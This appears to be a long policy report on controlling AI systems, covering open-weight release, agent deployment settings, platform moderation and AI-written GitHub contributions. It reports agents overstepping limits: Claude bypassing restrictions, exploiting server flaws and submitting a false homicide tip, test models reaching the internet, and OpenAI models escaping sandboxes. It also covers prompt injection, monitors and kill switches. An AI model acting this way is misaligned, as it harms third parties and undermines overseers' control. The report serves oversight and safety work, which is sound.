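Openness also limits the power of a few companies and governments. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The events of June made this argument much more concrete. Someone with a local copy doesn't have to send private code to a competitor, show a passport or qualify as a trusted partner. Anthropic and OpenAI exclude lone penetration testers from their higher tiers, but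 those testers can download GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can help defenders. Local copies also let communities adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, without training one from scratch.

The case for restriction is that publishing a model too early creates a danger that lasts as long as copies exist, while waiting too long deprives the public of only some months of benefit. Even a small chance of a very large harm can therefore outweigh a real benefit, especially when waiting would reveal more about the danger.

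Supporters of restriction can also apply the marginal argument to benefits. If only the added risk of a release counts, then only its added benefit should count too. A hospital that wants private summaries of patient notes, or a researcher who wants to study how models work, can usually manage with an open-weight model from last year. Restricting a new model would deny them only its new abilities, which may be the same ones that worry security experts.

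For software flaws, a delay followed by release seems easier to justify than a permanent ban, because defenders can repair software in the meantime. The case for strict limits is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because human bodies can't be patched like software and a few months' delay would achieve less. But the attacker would still need materials and equipment, which gives governments another place to intervene. AISI's measurements cover only cyber skills, so they don't help with this case.

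### The 2024 review and what followed

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should limit open-weight models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares three approaches:

- Restrict the weights of certain models, for instance through bans, licences or export controls. This could keep dangerous abilities from attackers, but it would slow safety research and could drive talent abroad.
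- Monitor the models and build the capacity to respond. This allows narrower action later, but costs the government money and may require companies to disclose sensitive information.
- Accept or promote openness. This burdens developers least but leaves the government less able to understand and reduce the risks.

The agency recommended monitoring but no immediate restrictions, partly because the risks would persist if other countries didn't restrict their own models. That reason is stronger now. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, about three months further behind than Kimi. If the United States had banned its own companies from publishing weights, attackers would still have had the Chinese model, which was better.

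NTIA also warned that poorly chosen thresholds would miss some harms. The US definition of a dual-use foundation model covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights), but people were already making sexual abuse images with much smaller models.

Since then, the US government has mostly monitored. It revoked an earlier order that required developers to report very large training runs, and the plan reported in August would exempt lower-cost open models from the new voluntary tests. CAISI has assessed several Chinese models. In its report on GLM-5.2, it considered the model probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at release, though still well below the strongest closed American ones. But the government has much less capacity to respond than to monitor, because publishing test results can warn defenders but can't take a model away from a Chinese company's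 users.

The industry is still divided over open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American ones, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution. Each man's position fits his company's interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run models and Anthropic sells access to its own.

### Options between open and closed

Staged release gives a model to progressively larger groups so the developer can look for problems before publishing the weights. Moonshot let people use Kimi K3 before releasing its weights, which gave the UK and US governments time to test it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, about a week before the planned release of the weights. The public could use Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and download it in November.

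These cases show that staging is practical and that outsiders can use the interval. They aren't evidence that staging prevents harm, because Moonshot later published the weights both times. A few weeks is also short compared with the months defenders need to repair software. A longer first stage for security teams would help more, but competition gives developers a reason to keep it brief.

Z.ai took two extra weeks to assess the safety of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That may influence a large cloud company, but an attacker can ignore the licence. Fasano and colleagues found weak safeguards a month later, which shows that an assessment before release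 isn't enough by itself, because its value depends on what the developer does with the result.

A useful test has to cover what a model could do after someone modifies it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained versions for harmful tasks and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is much more informative than testing only the version with its safeguards intact. But the result can become outdated. Ansari points out that repeated attempts, longer reasoning and better tools can all raise a model's abilities without further training.

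Developers can also try to build safeguards that survive modification. They can train the model to resist harmful retraining, or remove dangerous material from the training data so that an attacker has less to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. Filtering seems better suited to a narrow subject such as dangerous viruses than to computer attacks, which draw on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Other studies have shown that attackers can still disable safeguards by retraining, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to test how long a safeguard would last.

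Retraining affects only the controls inside the model. Ansari notes that external controls can persist, so a website can still block an agent from logging in, however the agent's operator has changed the model's weights.

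## What can be controlled in the way a model is set up and run?

Deployment settings are separate from the model's weights, so an operator can apply them to a downloaded model as well as a served one. An agent's operator has eight main settings to consider.

| Setting | Who usually sets it | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Operator, on top of the developer's own | Mistakes that somebody thought of beforehand | Almost nothing |
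| Available tools | Operator | Whole kinds of action, such as sending email | Any task that needs the missing tool |
| Account permissions | Operator, within what each website offers | Actions beyond the job, such as deleting old posts | Time to set up; failed tasks |
| Approval before an action | Operator | Errors that a reader can spot | A person's time, and the wait for that person |
| Isolation from live systems | Operator | Effects on anyone outside | Any work that needs live systems |
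| Spending and rate limits | Developer and operator | Very large volumes; runaway bills | Delays at busy times |
| Logs | Developer and operator | Repeats of the same harm, if somebody reads them | Storage, privacy and reading time |
| A means of stopping the agent | Operator; also the developer of a served model | Further harm, once somebody notices it | Interrupted work |

The company that sells a consumer agent makes most of these choices in advance, and the user mainly decides which accounts to connect.

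### Written instructions and missing permissions

Standing instructions are text that a model receives before every task. The garden-tool company could tell its agent never to make claims about a named person. That instruction takes a minute to write, and no simple software rule could replace it. But the model has to interpret it correctly every time, and other text can conflict with it. An agent that researches a blog post reads pages written by strangers, which may contain a hidden instruction to add a link or change the subject. Security specialists call this prompt injection. According to SC Media's *AI control points*, a guide for corporate security teams, telling a model to ignore instructions in documents isn't a control.

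Withholding a permission works even if the model misinterprets its instructions. An agent with no login to the blog can't post there, whatever it reads on a web page. SC Media recommends giving an agent only the tools each task needs, enforcing the limit in the software that connects the model to the tool, and withdrawing access when the task ends. On a blog, that could mean an account that can create drafts but can't publish them or change older posts. With these limits, the agent will sometimes fail at a reasonable task because nobody foresaw what it would need.

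A permission can also allow more than the person granting it realises. Anyone who lets an agent run commands has in effect given it access to every program that the account can start. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, then coming back to the computer a few minutes later to see the agent opening the page in an ordinary browser window. Willison hadn't told it to control a browser and had thought it couldn't, but it had run commands to open browsers and look through the list of open windows.

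### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

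On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to one about an unsolved murder, with a Philadelphia police form for sending in tips. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic on the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

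Every item on that list was sensible, but together they left a gap. A tool that could load pages but not submit anything would have closed it, even if nobody had anticipated murder tips. That restriction would also have broken many of the example tasks, since even a search box can be a form. Using saved copies of the pages on a closed network would have kept the forms usable without submissions reaching anyone, but someone would have had to build the copies.

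The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the event, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay unacceptable. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A written limit is therefore least reliable when it blocks the agent from its goal. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. In the meantime, Bot Mutiny reports, it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Removing a permission in this way is more dependable than adding more prohibitions.

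Permissions also need to account for link-shortening services. If a tool checks only the address that the agent enters, it doesn't check the page that a shortened link leads to.

### Drafting, asking first and posting freely

The garden-tool company could set up its agent in three ways. The safest is to have the agent draft the post and an employee copy it into the blog. The agent needs no login, so it can't publish by mistake or by following instructions on a web page. For one post a week, copying adds a few minutes to the time the employee spends reading the draft.

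Alternatively, the agent could send its finished post to a queue, and the blog's software would publish it once an employee approved it. This saves the copying, but the control is weak if the agent has a full login and only an instruction to ask first, because it can still publish without asking. Anthropic's October account includes a failure of this kind, in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The approval should also apply only to the exact text the employee saw, so that any later change sends the post back to the queue.

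Letting an agent post without review is fastest, and it is reasonable for some content. If the agent updates a shop's opening hours from the company's own records, mistakes are easy to see and correct. A false claim about a named gardener is harder to correct, because customers and search engines may have copied it before the gardener complains.

Approval works only if the person reads what they approve, which is hard when there are many posts. Suppose it takes six minutes to read a post and check its main claims. One post a week is easy to manage, but a hundred posts a day would take ten hours, so an employee with one free hour would have to skim them or approve them unread. Reading the post may not be enough, because a false claim can look plausible to someone who hasn't seen the agent's sources.

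Even specialist reviewers can miss problems they have been warned about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flaws in some of the company's training environments, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Someone who approves a routine queue of blog posts gets no such warning, so they have less reason to look closely.

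It makes sense to have people review the actions that matter most. SC Media suggests requiring approval for outputs that trigger automated processes, change who has access to something, or affect live systems. The garden-tool company might require approval for any post that names a person, makes a comparison with a competitor's product, or gives safety advice about pesticides. The rest could go out unread. Sorting the posts would require a content filter, and the company would have to accept that the filter would miss some bad posts, which would then be published without review.

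### Isolation from live systems

A capable agent with internet access may act outside its assigned task, as happened in a test by AISI. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, which was their usual practice at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model was running without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so an ordinary agent would not necessarily do this at the same rate. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

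Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The false statement may have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if the isolation fails.

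Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to several more:

- Block every outside connection except the one to the model, keep the keys to that connection outside the sandbox, and check the whole set-up before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
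- Confirm that the task is possible, because agents often look for another way when it isn't.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes beyond the agreed scope.

In its own tests, Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This took staff time and delayed other work. The company paused its outside security evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training.

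Since its agent has to publish, the garden-tool company could use full isolation only for test runs on a private copy of its blog. For live work it would need narrow connections, such as a research tool that can read the web but send nothing and a publishing tool that can reach only the blog. A prompt injection could still spoil the draft, but it couldn't make the agent post on other websites or email the company's customers.

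### Limits and logs

Developers already limit how fast each customer can use a served model. Ansari reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, customers on the lowest tier could send 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens (roughly, word fragments) a minute. Even on that tier, an agent that reads 100,000 tokens to write each post could write 432 posts a day. A limit like this would slow a campaign to publish thousands of posts from one account, but it would not stop a weekly blog from suddenly publishing every hour.

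The operator can set a much tighter limit on the publishing tool. If the tool accepts only one post a week, a faulty agent can't fill the blog overnight, and the limit doesn't affect the company unless it wants to publish more often. A spending cap similarly protects the operator when an agent gets stuck in a loop. Neither limit prevents a single harmful post, which costs very little to generate.

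Logs record what the agent received, what it did and which account it used. SC Media warns against letting several people or services share one key, because nobody can then tell whose request caused a problem. In the documentation that Ansari reviewed, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring records for 30 days by default, unless a customer had approval for a different arrangement. Google recorded administrative changes automatically, but customers had to switch on the logs that show who accessed data. A company that didn't do so could have much less evidence than it expected after an incident.

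An operator can keep logs and still miss a problem recorded in them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the four break-ins. The search had missed some transcripts, so the fourth incident, from January 2026, was found only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The logs let Anthropic identify and notify the affected organisations, but in one case about seven months late. Few operators could afford a search on that scale, but the garden-tool company wouldn't need one, since an employee could read the record of each weekly run in a few minutes.

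### Stopping an agent, and OpenAI's autumn changes

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then changed how it runs models during research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the resulting approach, which is to contain models during research, test and closely monitor them when staff use them, and protect against misuse after release.

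The main change is isolation. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that it built an offline environment for them, then had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (computers simulated in software to keep programs apart), found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks meant to be isolated from each other. It is much better to find these routes in a supervised exercise, but if the strongest models can find them, an operator can't assume that a sandbox that contained last year's model will contain the next one.

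OpenAI also built a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every job that runs a model on the company's research infrastructure and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself goes down, the models' output also stops. This is safer than letting the models continue, but it interrupts legitimate research whenever the system has a fault.

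The 35 seconds aren't directly comparable with the two and a half hours, because the longer figure is the whole time the agent ran, while the shorter one is counted from when someone decides to stop it. If a monitor took two hours to raise the alarm, a faster switch would have saved little time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work at OpenAI now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This addresses part of the delay, but only for that event.

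OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft.

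OpenAI says its research settings differ from those in which customers use its released models, so Control Room doesn't give the garden-tool company a switch. The company's simplest switch is to cancel the agent's login to the blog, which prevents further posts even if the agent keeps running, though no switch can recall a post that people have already read. The company should test this before an emergency, because platforms differ in how they handle cancelled access, according to SC Media.

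### How far can these controls be relied on?

In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty controls that can apply while a model is running. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven verify what happened, for example through cryptographic signatures that show whether anyone has altered a tool call. The other seven enforce limits and include permissions, sandboxes, rate limits, filters and off-switches. The list includes most of the deployment settings above, as well as controls that are not deployment settings.

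Fifteen of the twenty controls have commercial versions in use. Two could be ready in two to three years, two need more fundamental research, and one exists only as an idea. A control counts as in use if at least one major provider sells the technical basis for it, which is a modest standard. Sandboxing counts, for example, but only OpenAI offered a ready-made sandbox. The other three providers mostly left customers to build their own.

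Ansari then rates how well each control would stop people in four roles, each at three levels of capability, up to that of a state. The table shows how many of the twenty controls are adequate against a hostile user and against a hostile operator.

| Capability of the adversary | Adequate against a user | Adequate against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (state-level) | 3 | 0 |

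Against a state-level operator, seventeen controls are inadequate and three give partial protection. Such an operator can run models on its own machines, out of any provider's reach. The partial rating for rate limits looks generous. It rests on the argument that a state would still need a commercial platform to work at commercial scale, but a state with enough computers and a downloaded model wouldn't.

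These ratings are one researcher's judgements, based largely on providers' documentation from May 2026, not on attempts to defeat the controls. Some of the evidence is already dated, since OpenAI planned to close one of the listed evaluation services at the end of November. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty for readiness, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Their agreement scores 0.74 on a common measure where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, but only 0.53 if disagreements of every size count equally. With seven items, one more disagreement could change either score considerably, and Ansari warns against reading too much into them.

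The check also concerned readiness, so it doesn't support the numbers in the table, some of which are open to dispute. For example, reports of a model's test results are rated adequate against someone who has retrained the model, even though that person could decline to run the test. Ansari marks this rating for reconsideration. The general pattern seems more reliable than any single number because it follows from who controls the machines.

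### Operators who don't want the controls

Most of these settings protect other people from the operator's agent at the operator's expense. If the garden-tool company has an employee check every claim, it pays the wages and accepts the delay, while much of the benefit goes to gardeners. A careful company may still do it to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but a busy one may write a policy and never enforce it. SC Media calls a requirement with no place where it is enforced a "documentation artifact, not a control".

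A shop that wants to post fake reviews of its rivals has no reason to use these controls. It will give its agent every login it needs, require no approval and delete the logs. The settings are then working as the operator intends.

A developer that serves a model can attach conditions to its use, as Anthropic did with the organisations that test its unreleased models. But those conditions don't apply to ordinary customers of Anthropic's safeguarded models, and a developer would find it hard to check whether customers followed such conditions. The developer can still close the account of a shop that generates fake reviews, unless the shop runs a downloaded model. In that case, the first party able to refuse the reviews is the website where the shop wants to post them.

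## What can hosting platforms do?

Hosting platforms come in three kinds. Model repositories, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, distribute weights for people to run elsewhere. Cloud marketplaces run other companies' models for paying customers. Publishing platforms, such as GitHub, blog hosts and social networks, carry what people and agents produce. GitHub is also a model repository, because developers store AI programs there. A shop that writes fake reviews may depend on two of these kinds, a model repository to download a model and a publishing platform to post the reviews.

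Size affects how closely a platform can check what it hosts. *AI Exchange Platforms* (Schneider and Abraham, 2025) gives coarse estimates of 400,000 models and applications on Hugging Face and 230,000 on Civitai, but only 3,000 on Amazon's marketplace and 2,000 each on Microsoft's and Google's. Staff at a marketplace that small could examine every listing before it goes on sale, whereas a repository that lets anyone upload mostly has to react to complaints.

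### Why a model is harder to moderate than a post

A moderator can judge a post by reading it, but a model can produce millions of different posts, depending on what its users ask for. Gorwa and Veale (2024) point out in *Moderating model marketplaces* that a generative model is both content and a tool. It can reproduce text or pictures from its training data, so hosting the model may amount to hosting them. People can also use it to make things that neither its developer nor the platform had in mind.

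A platform could judge a model by the uploader's intention, by what people have already done with it, or by what they might do with it. Intention is the easiest to check because the title and description usually reveal it, but a dishonest uploader can write a harmless-sounding description. Evidence of misuse appears only after the harm has happened, and it usually comes from outside the platform. Banning every model that could be misused would remove nearly all general-purpose models, including those that hospitals and researchers use.

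### What the repositories removed

Gorwa and Veale's cases date mostly from 2018 to 2023, when the platforms were still working out their rules. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum notorious for hate speech. He had it post more than 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it on the site. But the staff couldn't find a licence or entry check that would limit the model to research, and they eventually blocked access completely.

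GitHub responded differently to two tools for making fake images. It left up a popular program for swapping faces in videos, which could be used for satire, though for a time it apparently required users to log in before downloading it. When users uploaded copies of DeepNude, which turned ordinary photographs of women into nude images, GitHub quickly removed them. A tool with one abusive purpose is much easier to judge than one with several uses. Even so, several copies of DeepNude were still on GitHub in autumn 2023, four years later.

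Security tools caused more trouble. In 2021 GitHub removed a program that exploited four flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Hacking groups were already exploiting those flaws. Security researchers protested because they normally publish such programs once a fix exists, and they were more suspicious because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then adopted a narrower rule against attackers using its own servers to deliver malicious software. The test program for the clinic's website would probably stay online under that rule.

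Civitai, which specialises in image models, had almost no moderation when it opened in late 2022. By autumn 2023 it had banned sexual images of real people, and its moderators reviewed new images from models labelled as depicting a real person or a child. But uploaders applied the label themselves, and someone making abusive images is unlikely to apply it. The site still hosted models that imitated particular people and models made for pornography, and a user could combine the two. Some users responded to the new rules by downloading models before Civitai could delete them. In April 2024 the company advertised private storage that would let users keep access to models deleted from the public site.

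Hugging Face published broader rules in 2023 that restrict malicious code, spam, and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, among other things. Moderators also consider where a model came from and how people have used it. The company mostly chose these rules itself, since the main platform and AI laws hardly addressed model repositories. Its public list of takedown requests from governments and companies had ten entries by November 2023. That count doesn't measure how well moderation worked, because it leaves out removals that nobody requested and harmful models that nobody reported.

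The rules also let Hugging Face remove a model that breaks its licence, which gives whoever wrote the licence some power over other people's speech. In 2023 the site removed a model apparently made to imitate the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader, citing a licence on the underlying software that banned political activities. Hugging Face said the rights holder had asked for the removal, but Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether officials had applied pressure. GitHub faced similar demands from China to remove programs in 2021 and apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

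A repository can also limit access without removing anything. Hugging Face lets uploaders require visitors to accept a licence and give contact details. For Meta's Llama 2, it admitted only people on an email list from Meta. This restores some access control, but only for the first download, and Hugging Face didn't verify the contact details at the time.

### One model, two sets of rules

Suppose the garden-tool company can buy the same model directly from its developer or through either of two cloud marketplaces. The refusals that the developer trained into the model, and any conditions it imposes on every seller, apply in all three cases. Each marketplace can add its own identity checks, filters, logs and banned uses. A request succeeds only if the developer's rules and the seller's rules both allow it. The company might therefore get a pesticide warning through one marketplace but not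 the other, because the second marketplace's own filter blocks it. A customer who gets a refusal may not know which company caused it, and so may not know where to appeal.

A marketplace's rules matter most for open-weight models, whose developers can't supervise individual customers. The marketplace can restore some of the monitoring that the developer gave up, because customers who rent its copy of a model have accounts that it can close. It has no such control over people who run the weights themselves.

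Ansari cites proposals for cloud companies to verify customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules. The idea originally applied to training large models, where an identifiable customer books many machines for a long time. Using a finished model involves huge numbers of small requests, often from other software, so it is harder to identify the person behind each one. Monitoring each request also reveals far more about people's private lives than monitoring a training run.

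A second set of rules adds little if it only repeats the first, as with the layered checks in Yang's tests. Cloud companies can add something different because they know about a customer's payments, rented machines and use of several models. For instance, they could notice that a customer has split a suspicious task between two developers' models. But customers who dislike a strict platform can move to a laxer one, so the developer's conditions set the minimum for all platforms.

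### What a publishing platform can do about agents

A publishing platform such as a blog host sees actual conduct, including how often an account posts, whether a hundred other accounts have posted the same text, and which posts readers complain about. It can act on this information within minutes, whichever model wrote the text. Its main controls rely on different kinds of information and fail in different ways.

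| Control | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account verification | The platform checks an email address, phone number or identity document | A verified person can hand the account to an agent |
| Bot label | The operator declares that the account is automated, or the platform infers it | Dishonest operators don't declare it, and inference also catches people |
| Posting limit | The platform caps how much one account can post | An operator can use more accounts |
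| Reporting and removal | Readers complain, and the platform removes the post or closes the account | The post has already been public |
| Agent identifier | A registry links each agent to a responsible person | Unregistered agents can pose as people |

Platforms have difficulty telling whether an account belongs to an agent. One automated check on GitHub flags accounts that are new or that copy an unusually large number of projects within a day. The check could also flag a keen beginner, and it would miss the garden-tool company's agent, which posts once a week from an established account. Platforms can also look for a provenance mark in the content, but many posts won't have one.

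The software-testing project Vitest avoids some of the guesswork by asking for a reply. Its maintainers label suspicious submissions "maybe automated", and these close after three days unless a real person responds. Replying takes an honest contributor little effort. The check works best against operators who have stopped paying attention, since a capable agent can write the reply too.

### Linking an agent to a person

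The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which a maintainer wrote after an agent attacked him online for rejecting its code, calls for rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to an owner. Platforms would have to enforce them. The post doesn't set out a detailed design, but a scheme could work like this:

1. The operator proves who they are to a registry, which might belong to a platform or be independent.
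2. The registry gives the agent an identifier and a secret key.
3. The agent uses the key whenever it signs in or posts, and the platform labels the post as automated.
4. Readers see the identifier, while the operator's name stays with the registry.
5. After a serious complaint, the registry contacts the operator or, under agreed conditions, discloses the name. Platforms can also block all of that operator's agents at once.

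This would help most when the operator is careless but honest. If the garden-tool company's agent published a false claim about a gardener, the gardener could reach someone able to stop it, even if the blog gave no contact details. The scheme would also work with any model, including a downloaded one.

An operator who wants to cause harm would run the agent through an ordinary personal account. Platforms would then have to detect unregistered agents, which is the problem the identifier was supposed to solve. They could encourage registration by giving registered agents higher posting limits, but a criminal might buy or steal a registered key and leave someone else to take the blame. The registry would also hold names that governments and thieves might want, so it should collect only the information needed to contact an operator.

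### AI-written contributions on GitHub

Open-source software offers the best evidence of how publishing platforms handle AI-written work, because so much of its activity is public. Outsiders contribute by opening a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer reviews it and merges it into the project or rejects it. Coding agents have made pull requests much easier to write, but maintainers still have to review them.

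Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month in 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. These are changes that projects accepted, so the increase measures growth in the amount of work, not how much of it is bad.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the effect of AI by comparing 2025 with a forecast, based on data from 2023 and 2024, of what the year would have looked like without a surge in AI-written contributions. Across 294 popular projects, people opened 6.8% more pull requests than forecast. This was about 520 extra a week, or fewer than two per project on average. The change in quality was larger. Projects merged contributions from one-time contributors 18% less often than forecast, so the share they accepted fell from roughly half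 to about four in ten.

The forecast had no comparison group without AI, so other changes in 2025 could have affected the result. Maintainers may also have become stricter with strangers, which would lower the acceptance rate even if the contributions were no worse. The numbers support the complaint that newcomers' work has become harder to accept, but we can't tell from them how much of the change AI caused.

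Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had explicitly marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. They found 1,786, in only 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, then stayed close to that level through July. Two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. The true number must be higher, since many maintainers reject bad work without using that word, but the burden is clearly uneven.

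### GitHub's new limits

GitHub has mostly given projects tools to set their own limits. Since February 2026, project owners have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from chosen collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in one project at a time (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Owners can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for someone count towards that person's limit, so GitHub doesn't need to work out who wrote the code.

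The cap suits projects where a few contributors open a great many pull requests. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said, "It's helped us want to review pull requests again", and the maintainers of Homebrew and OpenClaw also praised it. GitHub chose these three comments and published them without figures from before and after the change. The benefit may be narrower, because the 1,786 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data came from 1,074 authors, and the typical author had opened only one, which a cap wouldn't stop.

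The cap also applies to each project separately. With a limit of three, one account could still have 3,000 pull requests open across 1,000 projects. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across projects. It plans to exempt people automatically if, for example, they have an older account or the project has merged their work before. That would save maintainers time, but it would make established accounts more valuable to anyone who wants to buy or steal one.

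### Rules that projects write themselves

Many projects now publish a policy on AI-written contributions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. They found 281 policies:

- 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 14.9% forbid it.
- 67.3% require substantial human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it.
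- 48.8% require contributors to disclose that they used AI.
- 27.8% forbid AI-written comments and discussions, including in projects that accept AI-written code.

The last rule protects maintainers from arguing with a machine, but it can exclude people who use AI to translate. The publishing-software project Directus allows translation for this or a similar reason, and its approach seems better where contributors speak many languages. The researchers found no AI policy for most of the 2,000 popular projects, so the percentages don't describe open source as a whole.

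Projects enforce their policies mainly by closing bad pull requests with little or no review, banning the people who submit them, and refusing work from fully autonomous agents. Ghostty, a terminal program, also keeps a public list of people who have submitted poor AI work. Other projects can consult the list as a warning, but it can also spread mistaken accusations.

A few projects have restricted outside contributions more generally. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), tldraw and Flue reportedly close outside pull requests automatically and ask people to propose ideas in issues or discussions instead. Ladybird, a web browser project, no longer accepts public pull requests, although its policy doesn't establish that AI was the only reason. These rules don't require projects to detect AI, and people can still report bugs. However, newcomers lose a traditional way to learn and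 earn trust.

There is less evidence on whether the policies change behaviour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Chen and others in which projects that adopted an AI policy had more disclosure and fuller discussion of contributions. Better-organised projects may be more likely to write a policy, so the policy may not have caused all of the difference. In Raskin and colleagues' sample of rejected work, only 14% of authors disclosed their use of AI at the start. Not every project had asked them to, but disclosure can't be the main way to find bad contributions.

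### What happened at curl

The maintainers of curl have tried most of these controls on people who report security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, the form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Bans didn't work well either, because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, which had encouraged people to submit anything that might earn money.

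Reports then became less frequent, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it was too early to draw a conclusion. The project had also changed the platform it used to receive reports, and some slop still arrived. The problem was very different by April, when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, estimated that reports were coming in at a little over twice the 2025 rate. People had used AI for most of them, and their quality was high.

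By then curl had returned to its old reporting platform, and about 15–16% of reports described a real vulnerability, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and faced pressure it had never experienced.

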